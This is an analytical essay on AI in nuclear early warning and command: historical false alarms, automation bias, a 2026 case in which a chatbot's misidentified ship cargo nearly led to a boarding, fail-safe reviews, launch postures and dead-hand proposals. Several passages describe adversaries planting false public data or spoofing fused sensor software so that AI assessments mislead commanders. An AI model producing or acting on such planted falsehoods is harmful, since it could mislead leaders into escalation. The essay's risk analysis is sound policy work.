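On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar correctly detected a large research rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Its early flight resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Although Norway had announced the launch weeks before, the notice never reached the radar crews, and the alarm reportedly went up to President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes the track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Optimists emphasize that leaders waited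 for more data, while pessimists point out that a scientific experiment was brought to the president as a possible attack in a year when relations were good. The case also shows a limit of dual phenomenology, because a harmless rocket also produces a plume and a radar echo, so two sensors can both be working correctly and agree on a launch that is not an attack.

### Skill or luck

Optimists can cite more than four anecdotes. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have been threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences, which bring in more senior people, and no missile attack conference, which would have included the president. Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, told President Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent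 any irretrievable action.

The National Security Archive summarises an argument by Scott Sagan of Stanford University that such assurances miss the point. The same officers might have launched bombers or done worse during a serious crisis, or if the Soviets had tested a missile at the same moment. In his view, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the fault was their design of the command system. Brown himself had to report that testers could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

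The list is also biased toward false alarms that ended well, since one that led to nuclear war would have left few people to study it. Even without that bias, four escapes prove little. If each alarm had had an even chance of ending in catastrophe, all four would still have ended safely one time in 16.

How far the false alarms got is better evidence of how well the safeguards worked than the number of escapes. If the safeguards had been close to useless, one would expect a record of presidents about to order a launch. Instead, only the Norwegian alarm seems to have reached a head of state. Petrov's stopped with him, and the American ones stopped short of the president, though one reportedly came close. According to an account quoted by the National Security Archive, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from calling President Carter in November 1979 when he learned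 that other warning systems showed no launches. Kimball dates the call that woke Brzezinski to June 1980. The record still partly supports the optimists, because the officers rejected warnings that other sensors contradicted or had not yet confirmed. But in none of the four cases is there any record of a second kind of sensor confirming an attack, so there is little historical evidence of what people would do if one did.

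### Trust in the software

Petrov rightly distrusted his equipment. Operators would trust better software more, partly for good reason. If a filter cut the infrared channel's false alarms in the invented example from 100 to 20, a single alarm would mean about a 5 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent. But the filter's record would be based on natural clutter, so it wouldn't show how well the filter handles inputs designed to get past it.

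Hruby and Miller describe two opposite errors. People tend at first to reject a machine's advice when it conflicts with their experience, which researchers call a trust gap. Over time, many develop automation bias and defer to the machine even against their own expert judgement. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both errors in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human or an AI, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results are a better guide to whom to train than to how a warning crew would behave.

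In war, however, trained crews have believed false warnings. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after their systems had classified the planes as missiles. The crews had to decide within seconds whether to fire.

Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green warned in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation bias, together with pressure to fight at machine speed, could increase the risk of unintended escalation. But they also argued that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time.

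Chatbots may add to the problem in intelligence work. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists skill degradation among the nuclear risks of AI, along with misplaced trust, unskilled use and shorter decision times. An officer who had never interpreted raw sensor data would have trouble doing what Petrov did.

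Procedure also determines how much someone who doubts a warning can do. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, a detected launch triggers an automatic warning to the leadership, while the duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the alert is an error. Leaders may therefore receive the alarm before they hear the objection. In the United States, NORAD checks the alert before leaders are warned. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress in 2020 that he favoured a human "on the loop" for missile detection, meaning someone who supervises the process but doesn't have to approve each step. That would be faster, but the software's assessment would stand unless someone objected.

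### The Chinese ship

A recent case shows how a false report can gain credibility as it moves up the chain of command. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

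*US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to examine intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war".

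The case is good evidence that military staff will act on a false machine-generated finding when it reaches them in a familiar format. Shaw and colleagues had recorded a similar worry a few months earlier from one of the 32 experts they interviewed, who feared that a polished briefing from a language model might lead a president to assume subordinates had already weighed its contents.

The chatbot's error in the ship case did not involve a warning system, however, and nobody has reported an attacker. A closer look caught the error, as in 1979 and 1980, but planning a boarding leaves more time for checking than a missile's half-hour flight. An adversary could exploit the same weakness by planting false public information for a chatbot to find. Officials who spoke to CNN described a patchwork of AI tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly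 launches military operation over AI-generated information*, so defences against such planting would vary from office to office.

### Fail-safe reviews

In its publications over five years, NTI has grown more worried about AI in early warning but has never treated it as simply bad. Hruby and Miller judged in 2021 that adding AI to existing sensors was "likely stabilizing if the risks are managed". They also thought a person in the loop might struggle to notice an AI error or to reach an independent result in time. The transparent systems and test protocols they wanted did not yet exist, so they called for open research on fail-safe protocols.

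Experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues (2025) said that better sensors and data fusion could reduce false warnings, but that an adversary might also use false information to "prompt a mistaken nuclear retaliation". Some feared "good decisions based on bad information", which a human in the loop would not prevent. The interviews show a range of expert opinion, not a consensus, and the researchers did not test any warning system.

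By September 2026, Isabelle Williams was arguing in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that human control means little if leaders depend on AI assessments or have no time to question them. She wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to protect nuclear and related systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but Williams doubts that either assumption holds for AI.

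Such a review would be most useful if it measured the overlap between sensor channels, which accounts for the difference between 91 per cent and 9 per cent in the invented example. Waiting for natural false alarms to coincide would take far too long, so reviewers would have to feed deceptive data into the shared software and count how often both channels err together. They would also have to check whether crews still call the radar site when the fused picture is convincing. The fake attack would have to be kept off the live displays, which NORAD failed to do in 1979. Since 1980, it has had a physically separate site for testing its warning software.

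## Could a believed false alarm lead to a launch?

A president who believed a false alarm would still have to decide how to respond. The risk of a launch depends heavily on whether that decision must be made before the missiles are due to land. A country that wants to launch under attack has only minutes to decide, while one that plans to absorb the first strike before retaliating can wait, and its leaders will discover a false warning when nothing explodes.

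### Minutes or hours

According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu et al., 2023), the United States adopted its launch-under-attack posture in 1979. Planners feared that a surprise Soviet strike would destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos, so they required the missiles to be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for everything else. In *The Author Responds* (2024), the physicist Frank von Hippel expects that Strategic Command would press the president to launch if it were convinced that the attack was real. He believes the United States may have held only one exercise to train a president for this decision, in October 1977.

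How sure a leader should be before launching depends on how bad a mistaken launch would be compared with losing the chance to fire before the missiles land. If a mistaken launch would be ten times as bad, a leader weighing only those two losses should launch only if the odds that the attack is real are better than 10 to 1. In the invented example with two sensor channels, two alarms gave odds of about 10 to 1 if the channels were independent, which is borderline. With the 10 per cent overlap in false alarms, the odds were about 1 to 10, so launching would make sense only if a mistaken launch were less than a tenth as bad as the lost chance.

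How much a country would lose by waiting depends on which of its weapons would survive a first strike. Most submarines at sea would survive, so Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, has little reason to launch quickly. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles also survived. If that is right, the United States would lose much less by waiting than planners feared in 1979.

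Other countries may be moving towards faster launches. The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes American claims that China may be adopting a launch-on-warning posture. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, has said that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. Some analysts see a similar shift in India, which stores Agni missiles in sealed canisters that allow crews to attach the warheads in advance. China and India both pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but these pledges offer little protection against a false alarm, because leaders who believe the alarm will think the other side has already struck.

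Between neighbours, there may be no time to confer. In the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In such a case, an attacker could do as much damage by causing software to misclassify the warhead on a real missile as by faking a missile.

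Falcone and colleagues want the United States to replace launch under attack with "decide under attack", an idea they credit to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike by some or all of the nuclear forces. The president would cancel the strike if the warning proved false, and the forces would carry it out if the warning proved true, even if the president had died or lost contact with them. This would remove the main reason to act on sensor data alone, so the president could wait for explosions, which are far harder to fake than a radar track.

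The proposal's advocates acknowledge that an attacker might fake a convincing attack across several systems, wait for the delayed order and then cut communications so that the president could not cancel it. They reply that after a false warning the country's other communication links would still be intact. That is reasonable, but the scheme's safety then depends on what the forces do if no message arrives. An order that lapses without confirmation is safer against deception than one that stands until someone cancels it, but it is a weaker deterrent, because killing the president might prevent retaliation.

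### Who would fake an attack

A state that faked an attack by its own forces would only invite retaliation, and Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear rival to hide real missiles instead. They expect fake attacks to come from a weaker state or a terrorist group, which might hope to start a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two powers. James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, has explored the same scenario. Su and colleagues also cite a dialogue between Chinese and American experts that considered cyber operations by third parties trying to provoke a conflict.

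Third parties have a plausible motive to trigger a launch with a false alarm, but they would struggle to do it. They would have to produce matching readings on satellites and radars, make the attack appear to come from the right country, and escape detection until a leader had acted. The states most capable of this are nuclear powers that a war would also endanger. Better AI hacking tools may help less capable actors catch up, but anyone with access to both sensor feeds could bypass the AI model. AI matters to the catalytic scenario mainly where the target relies on models to interpret intelligence, because a third party can plant false public information much more easily than it can tamper with a warning satellite.

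War games give some idea of what people would do with access to an enemy's nuclear networks. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics from several countries. In a tense crisis, many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's NC3 did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. These results fit the view that attackers are more likely to aim for concealment and disruption than fakery.

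An intruder might also cause a false alarm by accident. The Chinese and American experts worried about espionage inside nuclear command networks and about attacks on systems that serve both civilian and military users. A spy who altered a data feed while trying to copy it could create a false reading, and would have no more control over its timing than anyone had over when the chip failed in 1980.

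### Escalation without a faked launch

SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, examines routes to nuclear war that involve AI but no false missile warning. It distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state escalates without expecting to, usually because it has crossed a threshold that matters to its rival. Johnson has also written about inadvertent escalation, and the paper cites his work when explaining how misperception and faulty information could lead to nuclear use.

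The problem arises largely because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which analysts call entanglement. US early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. An enemy might use AI to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack on such a satellite to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and Washington might conclude that someone was trying to disable its nuclear deterrent. Su and colleagues report that in 2024 and 2025, during the conventional war in Ukraine, AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so damage to a warning system does not automatically lead to escalation. However, operators cannot use a disabled radar to check a false alarm from a satellite.

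AI that recommends conventional attacks could have a similar effect. CJADC2, the Pentagon's architecture for conventional command networks, is meant to give commanders software that analyses battlefield data and suggests responses. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, CJADC2's main lines of effort include integration with NC3 where "appropriate". A commander might choose a limited strike suggested by the software without realising that the target also supports the enemy's nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that opaque recommendations can bias people towards acting, and that an adversary could corrupt the models that produce them.

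The Soviet computer program VRYAN is a precedent for bad data distorting a nuclear assessment. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how the program, which estimated the risk of an American first strike, received selective data that tended to confirm Soviet fears. In their account, this bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Soviet officials, not an enemy, had skewed the data. The program reported no missiles, but it still affected how they interpreted NATO's actions.

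Entanglement and misperception long predate machine learning and would remain without it. AI adds speed and recommendations whose reasoning a commander may be unable to check. These routes seem more likely than a faked missile attack because no one has to deceive two sets of sensors at once. They also tend to unfold over hours or days, which gives people more chances to notice an error.

### The dead hand debate

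So far, a person has always decided whether a warning should lead to a launch. In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States consider removing that person. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving leaders too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and give the order. They considered three conventional remedies: forces better able to survive a first strike, pre-emptive attack based on intelligence, and new missiles near an adversary's borders to put it under the same time pressure. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select one of the responses the president had chosen in advance, and direct the forces. They acknowledge in the article, which was also published by Air University, the US Air Force's professional school,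 that AI is "no panacea" and has failed many times.

The name comes from the Soviet dead hand, also called Perimeter. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Lowther and McGiffin quote a retired commander of Russia's missile forces as saying that the system still works and that Russia has improved it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, mentions media reports that it now uses AI, but these reports are weak evidence.

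The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes eerie similarities between the American proposal and Perimeter, but the differences matter more for deception. Perimeter required physical signs of an explosion and silence from Moscow, and a person still had to take the last step. A false missile track would not have been enough to trigger it. The American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, before anything had exploded, so an attacker who could fool that assessment would not also have to deceive a person.

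In the invented example, removing the human crew would make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose a machine launches whenever both sensor channels raise an alarm. If the channels are independent, natural errors would cause a mistaken launch about once in 2,700 years. With the 10 per cent overlap, they would cause one about once in 27 years. A crew that rejected nine out of ten of those false alarms would reduce the rate to about once in 270 years. An attacker able to trigger both channels at will would need only one attempt to make the machine launch. With a crew in place, the attempt might fail and reveal the intrusion.

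Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed both the problem and the solution in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019). He pointed out that a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile on a long route, so it gives leaders more warning time, and that submarine-launched cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades. He also warned that an adversary has every incentive to flood intelligence sensors with misleading data before a crisis, and that the sensors and communications links may themselves come under attack during one. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup communications, and sealed letters of instruction for submarine captains.

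Lowther replied that critics had attacked a straw man. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019), he presented AI as one of four options and denied that it had to be perfect, since people also make mistakes under stress. He wrote that layers of safeguards had prevented nuclear accidents and that AI would need them too. This addresses machine error but not deception, because an attacker looks for an input that gets through every layer. If a human veto is one of the layers, the system is no longer a dead hand in the sense that alarmed the critics. The two returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, also in War on the Rocks.

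### Automation as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to deter an attack, but a state might also want it for blackmail. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed alliance is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine, and so giving up the ability to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 British members of parliament in October 2024. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. In some versions, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian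 early warning detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The members of parliament read both kinds.

In the first public sample, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. When the threat was automated, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

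Unlike the public, the members of parliament saw no meaningful difference in the chance of nuclear use, putting it at 39.1 per cent with automation and 38.5 per cent without. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or found it easier to justify backing down to a machine. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarises the research as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, but only the public found them more credible.

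The results come from a questionnaire about an imaginary war, but they suggest why a state might build such a system, although the two researchers do not recommend it. The automated threat in the experiment would also be unusually easy for a third party to exploit, because faking the detection of a single NATO missile or aircraft would be enough, without simulating a nuclear attack. In the first survey, automation raised the public participants' estimate of the risk of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points, and that fear is part of the threat's appeal to a blackmailer. The members of parliament saw no significant difference in risk.

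### What governments have promised

No nuclear-armed state publicly says it wants a machine to decide on nuclear use. According to Saalman and to Su and colleagues, these states' commitments to human control differ in strength and scope.

| State | Public position on human control | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The 2022 posture review promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Arguably, through "informing" |
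| Britain and France | A 2022 joint paper with the United States uses similar wording | Arguably, for the same reason |
| China | A 2024 statement with Washington affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; a November 2025 white paper refers to "relevant weapon systems" | Not explicitly |
| Russia | No clear official position; the commander of its missile forces has called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical" | No |
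| India | No clear official position; retired officers advocate human oversight | No |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 international blueprint on military AI that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions | Not explicitly |

China's November 2025 white paper returned to a phrase China had used at the United Nations in 2021. The phrase does not name nuclear weapons, as the 2024 statement did, though Beijing has not necessarily abandoned that statement. The paper also describes plans for better strategic early warning and rapid response, which a launch-on-warning posture would need.

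American policy is also less settled than the 2022 review suggests. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to bar the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. In October 2024 a White House memorandum called for faster testing of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear risks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan recognised national security risks but put competitiveness ahead of regulation. Saalman noted in February 2026 that the administration had not published a nuclear posture review of its own.

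In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but such resolutions do not bind states. According to Su and colleagues, some governments without nuclear weapons objected to language promising human control in a US-led declaration on military AI, because it might seem to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the passage in 2023 to win their support.

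New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi low-hanging fruit, since few leaders would want to give up the power to decide on nuclear use anyway. The more serious gap is that the statement doesn't cover the information leaders receive, so a president who personally ordered a launch because of a spoofed warning would still be keeping the 2024 promise. The American, British and French wording partly closes this gap, because it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision. But no government has fully specified which actions those are. The wording might cover a filter that discards satellite tracks, or only the officer who reads the tracks that remain.

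Su and colleagues identify three main areas for AI in NC3, drawing partly on Alice Saltini's 2023 European Leadership Network study of the five recognised nuclear powers. These are strategic warning, targeting and decision support, all of which come before the order to launch. Saltini and a co-author later called pledges of human control "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to support them. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising and work through them function by function. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, likewise wants governments to examine every system that feeds into a nuclear decision (Shanahan, 2025).

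Such commitments would be difficult to verify because a foreign inspector could count missile silos far more easily than establish which software had processed a radar track. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, considers international limits unlikely for this reason, even with highly intrusive inspections. It argues that countries can still reduce the risks of their own systems by choosing uses of AI that leave time for human review and that they can isolate if something fails. Missile warning leaves little time for review in a country that may launch within minutes, and much more in one prepared to wait.
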